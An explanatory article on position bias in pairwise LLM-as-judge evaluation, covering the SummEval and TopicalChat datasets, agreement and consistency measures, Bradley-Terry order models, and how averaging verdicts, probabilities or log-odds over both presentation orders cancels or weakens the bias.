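# Judging each pair in both orders to remove position bias from LLM judges

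## Pairwise judging by language models and the effect of presentation order

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare texts in place of a human. Developers use LLM judges to test chatbots and summarisation systems because human raters are slow and costly, and older automatic measures, which mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended writing. In pairwise judging, the model reads two texts and names the better one. Its answer often depends on which text came first. This position bias is a systematic preference for the first or second text, independent of content. The usual remedy is both-order evaluation, in which the judge sees each pair twice, once with each text first, and the researcher combines the two results.

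### Scoring one text or choosing between two

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), which takes n candidate texts and returns a result R. Judging is pointwise when n = 1, pairwise when n = 2, and list-wise when n is larger. The result can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best. A pointwise judge usually gives its text a score, while a pairwise judge picks a winner under some prompts and scores both texts under others.

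Pointwise scoring of 16 summaries of one article takes 16 model calls, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 240, because there are 120 pairs. Researchers still use comparisons because choosing seems easier than scoring, for people and for at least some models. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, tested this on open models of up to 13 billion parameters. FlanT5-3B, which has 3 billion, reached a rank correlation of 14.5 with human ratings of coherence when it scored news summaries from 1 to 10, and 51.2 when it compared them in pairs (100 would mean an identical ranking). However, Llama2-chat-13B did better on coherence with scores than with comparisons, 53.2 against 40.9, once the scoring prompt set out detailed criteria and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

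Newer models also judged more reliably when they compared answers in pairs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimates how reliably a single judge could tell systems apart with unlimited test questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For current models that scored answers from 0 to 5, the estimate was between 0.798 and 0.929, depending on the question set. For judges that chose between each system and a fixed baseline, in both orders, it was 0.986. The pairwise trial covered only 11 systems, so its lead over the best result from 0-to-5 scoring is less certain than the figures suggest.

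A pointwise judge scores one text at a time, so it can't favor a text for being shown first or second. But *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a similar bias in pointwise scoring, caused by the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores.

### From prompt to verdict

A pairwise prompt can be very short. One template that Liusie and colleagues used gives the source text, then two summaries labeled A and B, then a question. The table shows this template filled in with an invented article, beside the same prompt with the two summaries swapped.

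| First order | Swapped order |
|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the library on Mondays. | The council voted on Tuesday to close the library on Mondays. |
| Summary A: The library will close on Mondays. | Summary A: The library will close for good. |
| Summary B: The library will close for good. | Summary B: The library will close on Mondays. |
| Which Summary is more consistent, Summary A or Summary B? | Which Summary is more consistent, Summary A or Summary B? |

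A judge that goes by content alone and prefers the Monday summary answers "Summary A" to the first prompt and "Summary B" to the second. A judge that answers "Summary A" to both prompts has picked a different summary each time. A pair is called a flip when the judge's pick changes with the order, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that are flips.

There are two common ways to read the verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its prompt. Where the software exposes these probabilities, Liusie and colleagues take the two that belong to the labels and rescale them:

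p = P("Summary A") / (P("Summary A") + P("Summary B"))

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.42 to "Summary A", 0.28 to "Summary B" and 0.30 to other words. Then p = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6, and the first text wins because p exceeds 0.5. These label probabilities are for a single prompt. The first-place rate, usually written P(A), is the share of comparisons in a whole set that the text shown first wins. It equals 0.5 for an unbiased judge when every pair appears in both orders.

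Some commercial services return only text. The researcher can then sample several answers to the same prompt and use the fraction that name the first text as p. If seven out of ten answers are "Summary A", p = 0.7. A single answer names a winner but doesn't show how close the call was.

Liusie and colleagues rank candidates by win ratio, which is a candidate's wins divided by the number of comparisons it took part in. When every pair of 16 summaries is compared in both orders, each summary takes part in 30 comparisons, so one with 18 wins has a ratio of 0.6.

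### SummEval and TopicalChat

To test a judge, researchers need texts that people have already rated. Two collections recur in the work on position bias.

For the first, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, picked 100 articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail news collection and gathered summaries of each from 16 summarisation models. Five crowd workers and three experts, all of whom had written papers on summarisation, rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

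- coherence, or how well the sentences build into an organised whole;
- consistency, or factual agreement with the article;
- fluency, the quality of the individual sentences;
- relevance, the selection of important content.

Fabbri and colleagues found that the average scores crowd workers and experts gave the same summaries had a correlation close to zero. They measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then reviewed the scores that differed by more than two points, this time seeing one another's ratings, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise probably reflects experts moving toward one another's ratings rather than agreeing independently. The expert scores are still the better standard, and Fabbri and colleagues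 used them to test automatic measures.

The systems also differ more on some of the four qualities than on others. Average coherence ran from 2.28 for the worst system to 4.18 for the best. On consistency, most systems averaged above 4.6 out of 5, which leaves little or no difference for a judge to find in many pairs.

The second collection starts from Topical-Chat, a set of about 11,000 conversations in which people discuss facts supplied to them. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) took 60 dialogue contexts from it and assembled six possible replies to each. Four came from one neural network under different sampling settings, one came from the original conversation, and one was newly written by a person. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, and each reply received three ratings. They judged whether it was understandable, natural and interesting, whether it maintained the context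 and used the supplied fact, and how good it was overall. The average Spearman correlation between two raters ranged from 0.49 for naturalness to 0.72 for overall quality.

Later papers renamed these qualities in different ways. Liusie and colleagues report coherence, continuity, engagingness and naturalness. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, report groundedness instead of continuity. Two papers' figures for "coherence" on TopicalChat may therefore refer to different columns of human ratings.

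TopicalChat is small, with 900 pairs against SummEval's 12,000, and in many of its pairs one reply is much better than the other. The two human replies averaged 4.25 and 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality, while the network's replies averaged between 2.29 and 2.76. Six replies make 15 pairs, eight of which compare a human reply with one of the network's. A competent judge should easily pick the better reply in most of those eight, in either order.

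### Measuring agreement with people

Pair-level accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the text that people rated higher. Liusie and colleagues leave out SummEval pairs with equal human scores, which have no right answer, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

Accuracy can flatter a biased judge. Suppose the better text happens to stand first in 8 of 10 pairs. A judge that always names the first text scores 0.8 whatever the texts contain. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement to expect from chance:

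κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people each gave their answers at their usual rates but independently. In the example, people pick the first text 80 percent of the time and the judge always picks it, so pₑ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and κ = 0. If people and the judge each pick the first text half the time, pₑ is 0.5, and an accuracy of 0.7 gives κ = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

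Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For n items without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge exchanges the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Many papers multiply the result by 100 and print 80. Mehri and Eskenazi chose correlation over kappa for their raters because a score of 4 is closer to a 5 than a score of 1 is, and plain kappa treats both as equal disagreements.

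Chiang and Lee describe two ways to compute a correlation on this kind of data. The first pools all 1,600 SummEval summaries into a single list. The second computes a correlation across the 16 summaries of each article and averages the 100 results. The second suits pairwise judging better because a win ratio comes from comparing summaries of the same article. The two methods can give different numbers for the same judge, so it is worth checking which one each paper used before comparing their correlations.

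### Order effects before and since 2023

Order effects in comparison were known long before language models existed. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, observed that the order in which people lifted two weights affected how they compared them. Researchers have since found such "time-order errors" in hearing, vision and taste, as *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* recounts. Order also affects how well people can tell stimuli apart. In *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024) pooled experiments in which people compared a fixed standard with a varying stimulus, and found that on average people distinguished the two better when the standard came first.

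Statisticians have long included order effects in models of paired comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, item i beats item j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), where π is an item's hidden worth. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that people in taste tests may prefer an item simply because it came first, and they describe an extension that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977. It multiplies the first item's worth by a constant γ, so if i comes first, it wins with probability γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ). With γ = 1.5, the first of two equally good items wins 60 percent of the time. The same constant is also used to model home advantage in sport.

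Designers of human rating studies usually shuffle the presentation order, as Fabbri and colleagues did for each SummEval rater. The prompt for the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 chatbot questions widely used in 2023, instructed the judge to make sure that the order of the responses did not affect its judgement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that this instruction did not work. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, compare answers by the open model Vicuna-13B with answers by ChatGPT and by a weaker open model, Alpaca-13B. Then they swapped the order and asked again.

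| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna-13B's win rate when first | Vicuna-13B's win rate when second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90% | 42 of 80 |

GPT-4 tended to prefer the first answer, while ChatGPT had a much stronger preference for the second. With ChatGPT as judge, someone could have made Vicuna-13B win or lose against ChatGPT just by choosing the order of the answers. The last column counts any change of outcome, so it cannot separate bias from random inconsistency on its own, but such large shifts in win rate in one direction are hard to explain as noise.

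The rows for Alpaca-13B suggest that swapping the order is less likely to change the verdict when the two answers differ widely in quality, at least with the stronger judge. Wang and colleagues found the same when they grouped pairs by the gap between the scores GPT-4 gave the two answers on a scale of 1 to 10. Verdicts often changed when the gap was one point or less, and were fairly stable when it was three or more.

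Three of the researchers also labelled the 80 pairs of Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT answers by hand as win, tie or loss. GPT-4, judging the answers in random order, had an accuracy of 52.7 percent and a kappa of 0.24 against their majority verdict. ChatGPT as a judge had an accuracy of 44.4 percent and a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. The individual raters averaged 71.7 percent and 0.54, but their scores were helped by the fact that each rater's own vote counted towards the majority. To reduce position bias, Wang and colleagues proposed, among other steps, averaging each answer's scores over the two orders.

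Position bias persists in models released since 2023. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that reversing the order of 1,120 answer pairs produced inconsistent verdicts on 76.2 percent of them for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4 percent for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 25.3 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. All three are small or economy models. In Anand's pairwise trial, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, and for one system the difference reached 25 points. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was 7.0 points, so if a paper always shows its own system first, position bias alone could account for a typical gain.

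In Anand's audit of preprints from 2024 to 2026, only 15.9 percent of those that reported a judged comparison of systems controlled the order of presentation. Some of the rest scored texts one at a time and had no order to control, so the share among papers that used pairwise judging is presumably higher.

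## Measuring position bias and telling it apart from random inconsistency

A judge's pick can flip when the texts are swapped for three reasons. The judge may have a position bias. Its answers may vary at random, in which case repeating the first prompt could have changed the pick just as easily. Or the two texts may be so close in quality that neither is clearly better, which leaves the pick to chance or position. Swapping the order helps against position bias, and more runs help against random variation, but close pairs may need no remedy.

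### One set of verdicts, five measures

Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of texts, X and Y. It sees each pair three times with X first and once with Y first. Each time, it answers A to choose the text shown first or B to choose the second.

| Pairs | X first, three runs | Y first, one run | Outcome, from the first run in each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, A, A | B | X wins twice |
| 5 to 7 | B, B, B | A | Y wins twice |
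| 8 and 9 | A, A, A | A | Flip, first place wins twice |
| 10 | B, A, B | B | Flip, second place wins twice |

The first run in each order gives 20 verdicts, of which 11 are A, so the first-place rate is 11/20 = 0.55. Three of the ten pairs are flips, so the flip rate is 0.3.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses three further measures. The first, position consistency, is the share of pairs on which the same text wins in both orders. Here it is 0.7, or one minus the flip rate. If the judge may also answer "tie", a pair that ends in a tie in one order and a win in the other counts as inconsistent.

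Repetition stability uses only repeats of an identical prompt. It is the share of a prompt's runs that gave the most common answer, averaged over all prompts. Nine of the X-first prompts score 1 and pair 10 scores 2/3, so stability is (9 + 2/3) / 10 = 0.97.

Preference fairness gives the direction of the flips. Let p be the number of flips towards the first place and r the number towards the second. Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of all flips:

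raw score = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

Preference fairness is the raw score rescaled to run from −1, when every pair flips towards the first place, to 1, when every pair flips towards the second. The raw score simplifies to r − p, so with n pairs the rescaled score is (r − p)/n, which in the example is (1 − 2)/10 = −0.1. When there are no ties, the first-place rate equals 0.5 minus half the preference fairness, so each can be calculated from the other.

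First-place rate and fairness both miss flips that cancel out. If a judge flips on 40 of 100 pairs, 20 toward the first position and 20 toward the second, its first-place rate is 0.5 and its fairness is 0, the same as for a judge that never flips. The flip rate counts those 40 pairs but doesn't show the direction of the flips.

Consistency should also be compared with what random answers would produce. If a judge chose between two answers at random with equal probability, it would pick the same text in both orders on half the pairs, on average. Consistency far below 0.5 is therefore unlikely to come from noise and suggests position bias, since a judge that always answered A would never pick the same text twice. In the example, pairs 8 and 9 look like position bias because the judge gave the same answer every time the same order was repeated. On pair 10, its answer varied even without a swap,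 so the change after swapping may be due to chance.

### Comparing flips with repeats

Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot questions, the judges compared 30 models with a fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, they compared ten models with a human solution and could also declare a tie. The judges made over 150,000 evaluations, according to the abstract. To measure stability, the researchers ran a sample of the prompts three times each at a temperature of 1, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

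Most capable judges had a stability above 0.85, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.95 or more on both sets. Shi and colleagues conclude that position bias in such judges isn't random variation. Stability and consistency are on different scales, so comparing them requires converting stability into the rate at which two runs of the same prompt disagree. With three runs and two possible answers, a stability of 0.90 means that 30 percent of prompts split two to one. Two runs from such a split disagree two times out of three, so the disagreement rate across all prompts is 20 percent. In general, the rate is 2 × (1 − stability), or somewhat less when ties are allowed. If order had no effect, the flip rate should be about the same as this disagreement rate. The table compares this estimate with the flip rates calculated from the published consistency scores.

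| Judge | Test set | Repetition stability | Flips expected from noise, at most | Observed flip rate | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | DevBench | 0.97 | 6% | 17% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DevBench | 0.95 | 10% | 24% | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 8% | 30% | 0.06 |
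| Claude 3 Haiku | MT-Bench | 0.89 | 22% | 43% | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | DevBench | 0.90 | 20% | 77% | 0.75 |

The noise estimates are rough because stability was measured on a sample of prompts, but the observed rate is about twice the noise estimate or more in every row. The clearest case is Claude 3 Haiku on DevBench, which usually repeated its answer when the prompt stayed the same but changed its outcome on 77 percent of pairs after a swap. Its fairness of 0.75 means that almost all of those changes, about 76 of the 77 percentage points, favoured the solution shown second.

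On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo's flips far exceed the noise estimate but nearly cancel, with about 18 percent of pairs flipping towards the second position and 12 percent towards the first. Order affected its verdicts, but not always in the same direction, so a single number for a model's position bias can mislead. The direction also changes between test sets. GPT-4 was close to neutral on MT-Bench but favoured the first solution on DevBench, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from neutral on MT-Bench to favouring the second on DevBench.

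Noise could explain the flips of the smallest judge, Llama-3.1-8B. Its stability on MT-Bench was 0.75, low enough to account for its flip rate of 31 percent, but a quarter of its answers were unusable, so both figures are doubtful.

### How much judges vary when nothing changes

Many evaluators set the temperature to 0, which tells the model to pick its most probable next word every time, and expect identical answers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this with four judges on one cloud platform. Each judge compared ten models with a fixed reference answer, which always came first, and repeated every comparison ten times. For each comparison, Ayyagari computed the share of the 45 possible pairs of runs in which the verdicts differed, then averaged this over a whole benchmark, such as Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval 2, which are both sets of open-ended user requests. Ayyagari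 calls the result the per-item flip rate, but the answers are never swapped, so calling it "repeat disagreement" avoids confusion with flips caused by order.

| Judge | Repeat disagreement, Arena-Hard | Repeat disagreement, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

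These averages combine stable and unstable comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its verdict on 87.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5 percent, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time, close to a coin toss. All four judges had similar disagreement rates on their unstable comparisons, but they differed in how many comparisons were unstable. Ayyagari suspects the inconsistency comes from the way cloud services batch and route requests, but did not isolate the cause. Partial caching of earlier answers may have made the measured rates too low.

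For Gemini, this noise mostly averaged out over hundreds of prompts. The top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs, although two mid-ranked models sometimes swapped places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

A judge can have low repeat disagreement and still be unfair. For example, a judge that always answered "first" would have zero repeat disagreement. A majority vote over many runs in one order doesn't remove position bias, because the vote settles on the verdict the bias favors.

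Randomising the order between repeats mixes position bias with random inconsistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1, in a random order each time. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts departed from the majority for their question. At temperature 0, with ten runs, the figure fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of these departures may be order effects, so the rates don't measure random inconsistency alone. They also aren't comparable with Ayyagari's rates, because departures from the majority are rarer than disagreements between two runs. If one run in ten departs from the majority, two runs picked at random disagree about 18 percent of the time.

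Yagubyan also reports that, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, answer A won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions, and interprets this as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written answer A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own writing could explain part of the result.

### Flips and the gap in quality

Wang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed GPT-4's verdict more often when its scores for them were close. Shi and colleagues extended this to judges that only pick a winner. They calculated each model's win rate against its opponent, counting a consistent win as 1 and a tie or inconsistent pair as one half, and defined the quality gap as the distance of that rate from 0.5. A model with 60 consistent wins, 12 inconsistent pairs and 8 consistent losses has a win rate of (60 + 6)/80 = 0.825 and a gap of 0.325. Length had little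 effect on consistency, but consistency rose with the gap for every judge, although individual results scattered widely around the trend.

This relationship follows partly from how the gap is defined. Every inconsistent pair pulls the win rate towards 0.5, so the gap can never exceed half the consistency. A judge that changed its verdict on every pair when the order was swapped would produce a gap of zero, however different the texts were. Avoiding this circularity requires a measure of the gap that doesn't use the judge's verdicts.

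*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used human ratings instead. It took 200 school texts from the CLEAR collection, which teachers had compared by how easy students would find them. It also took 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which people had scored from 1 to 6. Six small or mid-sized models judged the pairs in both orders. The table shows the consistency of three of them on the quarter of pairs that people rated closest together and on the quarter they rated furthest apart. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

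| Collection | Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Share of flips towards the first text | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.691 |
| CLEAR | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.825 |
| CLEAR | Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.676 |
| ASAP 2.0 | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.677 |
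| ASAP 2.0 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.674 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Gemma-3-4B | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.668 |

All six judges were more consistent on pairs that people rated far apart. Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs need not be a defect. They use the Bradley-Terry model with each text's strength on a logarithmic scale. If two texts differ in strength by Δ, the stronger wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). With Δ = 0.1 that is 0.52, so both results are about equally likely and a changed verdict is almost no evidence about the judge. With Δ = 3 it is 0.95, and a verdict for the weaker text is probably a mistake. Reversing a verdict changes its log-probability under the model by exactly the size of Δ, but a plain flip rate gives every pair the same weight.

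In a simulation, all the judges agreed with people on exactly 60 percent of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. The ranking got much worse as errors moved to pairs that were far apart. Among the real judges, consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for the closest quarter, and neither was statistically significant. With only 12 data points, from six models on two collections, the test could easily miss a moderate link, so the result doesn't show that overall consistency is useless. It does suggest that flips matter most on pairs people find easy.

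On CLEAR, 97 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's flips favoured the first text, while on ASAP 2.0, 97 percent favoured the second. Chance would have split the flips about evenly on each dataset. Position was therefore acting as a tie-breaker on close pairs, and which position it favoured depended on the task.

Position bias did little harm to the rankings because Brocai and Becker judged every pair in both orders and treated a flip as a tie. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78 percent of the CLEAR pairs, always towards the first text, and still ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. In a single fixed order, it would have picked the first text in all of those pairs. Brocai and Becker also acknowledge that close pairs matter more on a leaderboard of nearly equal systems, where they decide the ranking.

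### Identical texts and real summaries

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether position bias is still a serious problem. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of the same title by Shi and colleagues) calls it negligible. *BayesJudge*, by Zhang, Meng and colleagues, reports that one judge almost always favoured the second text when its verdict depended on position.

Soumik showed five judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B) 50 pairs of identical answers. The judges could choose A, B or tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which a judge chose the first answer minus the share on which it chose the second. No judge scored above 0.04, a net difference of two verdicts in 50.

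A judge could get that score of 0.04 by calling 48 ties and choosing the first text twice, or by choosing the first text 26 times and the second 24 times. In the first case, the judge has mostly noticed that the texts are identical, which reveals little about how it would judge two different texts of similar quality. In the second, the sample is too small to rule out a moderate position bias, since the margin of error for 50 forced choices is roughly ±0.28. Soumik treats this kind of bias as separate from sensitivity to a swap, and found that swapping still changed verdicts on real answers.

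Zhang and colleagues gave three other judges pairs of SummEval summaries in both orders, at temperature 0 and again with a tie option. They set aside the pairs that got the same outcome in both orders, and the table gives counts for the rest.

| Judge | Outcome changed with the order | First text chosen both times | Second text chosen both times | Other changes | Second-place share of same-position verdicts |
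|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 99.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | 91.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | 64.15% |

The 99.87 percent figure is 794 of the 795 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders. It doesn't show how common such pairs were, because it leaves out the rest of the pairs Haiku judged. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs for their main SummEval experiments. If all three judges saw that whole set, Haiku chose the second summary in both orders on 79 percent of all pairs.

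To put both papers on the same scale, we can subtract second-place from first-place choices and divide by the same total, here 1,000 pairs. This gives about −0.03 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.25 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.79 for Haiku. It leaves out the other changes, most of which probably involved a tie in one order. DeepSeek's 64 percent comes to a net of only 30 pairs in 1,000, about as small as anything Soumik found. The other two results are much larger, and different denominators don't account for their size.

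The papers have no judge in common, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Their prompts also differed. Soumik's asked for reasoning along with the verdict, while Zhang and colleagues' allowed only a single letter. But the kind of test could produce such a difference even with the same judge and prompt, as Zhang and colleagues' own model shows. It gives each pair a quality difference θ and a tie tendency τ, and each judge a position bias β, which is positive for a lean towards the first text. When text X comes first, the three outcomes have these weights:

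- X wins: e^(θ + β)
- tie: e^τ
- Y wins: e^(−θ − β)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the three gives its probability. When Y comes first, the sign of β changes but θ stays the same. With only one order, we can estimate only the sum θ + β, so a win for the first text could come from quality or position, and we need to compare both orders to separate the two.

The estimate of β for GPT-4o-mini was −0.57. If two different summaries are equally good (θ = 0) and τ is set to 0 for illustration, the judge picks the first with probability 0.17 and the second with probability 0.53, so Soumik's score is −0.36. If the texts are instead identical and the judge detects this, so that τ rises to 5, it returns a tie 98 percent of the time and the score shrinks to −0.01, even though the position bias β is unchanged.

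Without a tie option, testing a judge on identical texts can overstate its position bias. A judge with a very slight lean toward one position may choose it every time because the texts don't differ, even though any real difference in quality would outweigh the lean. Swapping the order of real pairs is closer to how people use LLM judges, but the flip rate depends on how many of the pairs are close in quality, and it includes random variation unless someone also repeats the prompts.

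In Ayyagari's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed its verdict when it repeated a judgment, so noise is an unlikely explanation for its flips on SummEval, though the prompts and the task were different. Ayyagari also ran a small swap test, in which Haiku compared answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite to 80 Arena-Hard prompts. The same model won overall in both orders. A preference for the second text as strong as the one on SummEval would probably have changed the winner. The preference therefore seems to depend on the task, the prompt or how different the texts are, and a measurement on one dataset may not apply to another.

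## Averaging the two orders

A judge's position bias can change in size and even direction from one dataset to the next, so a correction estimated on one may be wrong for another. Averaging the two orders requires no estimate of the bias, because each text appears once in the favored position. How completely the bias cancels depends on whether the researcher averages scores, probabilities or log-odds.

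### Scores, probabilities and log-odds

Wang and colleagues asked the judge to score both answers from 1 to 10. Their method, balanced position calibration, averages the score each answer gets when shown first with the score it gets when shown second. The answer with the higher average wins.

Suppose a judge adds one point to whichever answer comes first, and would otherwise give answer i a 7 and answer j a 6. With i first, the scores are 8 and 6. With j first, both answers get 7. The means are 7.5 for i and 6.5 for j, so averaging recovers the one-point gap. It can fail to recover the full gap when the scale caps a score. If the maximum is 10 and the answers would get 10 and 9 without the bias, answer i gains nothing from coming first, but answer j still gains a point. The means are then 10 and 9.5, so the gap is half what it should be.

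For probabilities, let p_ij be the probability that the judge picks text i when i comes first and j second, and let p_ji be the probability that it picks j when j comes first. Text i then wins from second place with probability 1 − p_ji, and probability averaging gives

p′ = (p_ij + 1 − p_ji) / 2

Text i wins if p′ is above 0.5. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah et al., 2024) states that averaging "eliminates positional bias", but questions whether it is the best use of a second call. The paper also tries estimating the bias from single-order judgments. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun et al., 2026) applies the same formula to every judge before ranking texts.

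The third option is to average log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. The researcher converts p_ij and 1 − p_ji to log-odds and takes the mean. Text i wins if the mean is above 0.

Probability averaging and log-odds averaging always give the same winner and differ only in how strong a preference they return. Both choose text i exactly when p_ij is greater than p_ji, meaning that the judge favors i when i comes first more strongly than it favors j when j comes first.

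### What cancels when the bias is constant

Suppose that when text i comes first, the log-odds that it wins are d + b, where d is how much better the judge considers text i than the other text, and b is how much the judge favors the first position. If the judge favors the second position, b is negative. This is Davidson and Beaver's extended Bradley-Terry model, with b equal to the logarithm of their constant γ. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyze more than 410,000 judgments that 21 LLM judges made in both orders.

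When text j comes first, the log-odds that j wins are −d + b, so the log-odds that i wins are d − b. The mean over the two orders is

[(d + b) + (d − b)] / 2 = d

Log-odds averaging therefore returns d exactly, however large the bias is. For probability averaging, the log-odds first have to become probabilities, using σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

p′ = [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)] / 2

The table gives the result for d = 1.

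| Bias b | Probability that i wins from first place | Probability that i wins from second place | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.047 | 0.520 |

The mean stays above 0.5, so text i wins in every row. But an unbiased judge would give it a probability of 0.731, and at b = 4 the mean is barely distinguishable from a tie. The mean falls because probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits how much the bias can help text i. At b = 2, the bias raises text i's probability by 0.222 when it is shown first and lowers it by 0.462 when it is shown second, so the two effects don't cancel.

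Biases of this size are realistic. With b = 2, a judge picks the first of two equally good texts 88 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to SummEval verdicts in which the log-odds of a win over a loss, leaving out ties, are 2(θ + β), so b corresponds to 2β. Their estimates of β were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so b is about −0.2, −1.1 and −4.7. A negative b weakens the mean as much as a positive b of the same size.

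Averaging bare verdicts loses more information than averaging probabilities. In the second row of the table, the judge's most likely verdict is for whichever text comes first. Counting each verdict as one vote gives a tie, although the probabilities still favor text i. The most likely verdicts conflict whenever b is larger than d in absolute value. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which looks at whether judges prefer text from their own model family, found that 55.4 percent of its pairs changed winner when the order was reversed, and it scores each of these pairs as one half. This removes the effect of a judge simply following position, but it also weakens any real preference the judge has.

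### How much weaker the averaged preference is

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out the size of this loss. They define a judge's sensitivity as the amount by which its log-odds rise for each unit of quality difference. In the notation used here, sensitivity is 1 for a judge without bias. For two nearly equal texts, probability averaging reduces it to

4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)) = 1 − D²

where D = 2σ(b) − 1 is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good texts minus the probability that it picks the second. If a judge picks the first 90 percent of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36 percent of its sensitivity remains. At b = 2 the formula gives 42 percent. The worked example comes close to that, since a mean of 0.611 has log-odds of 0.45 instead of 1.

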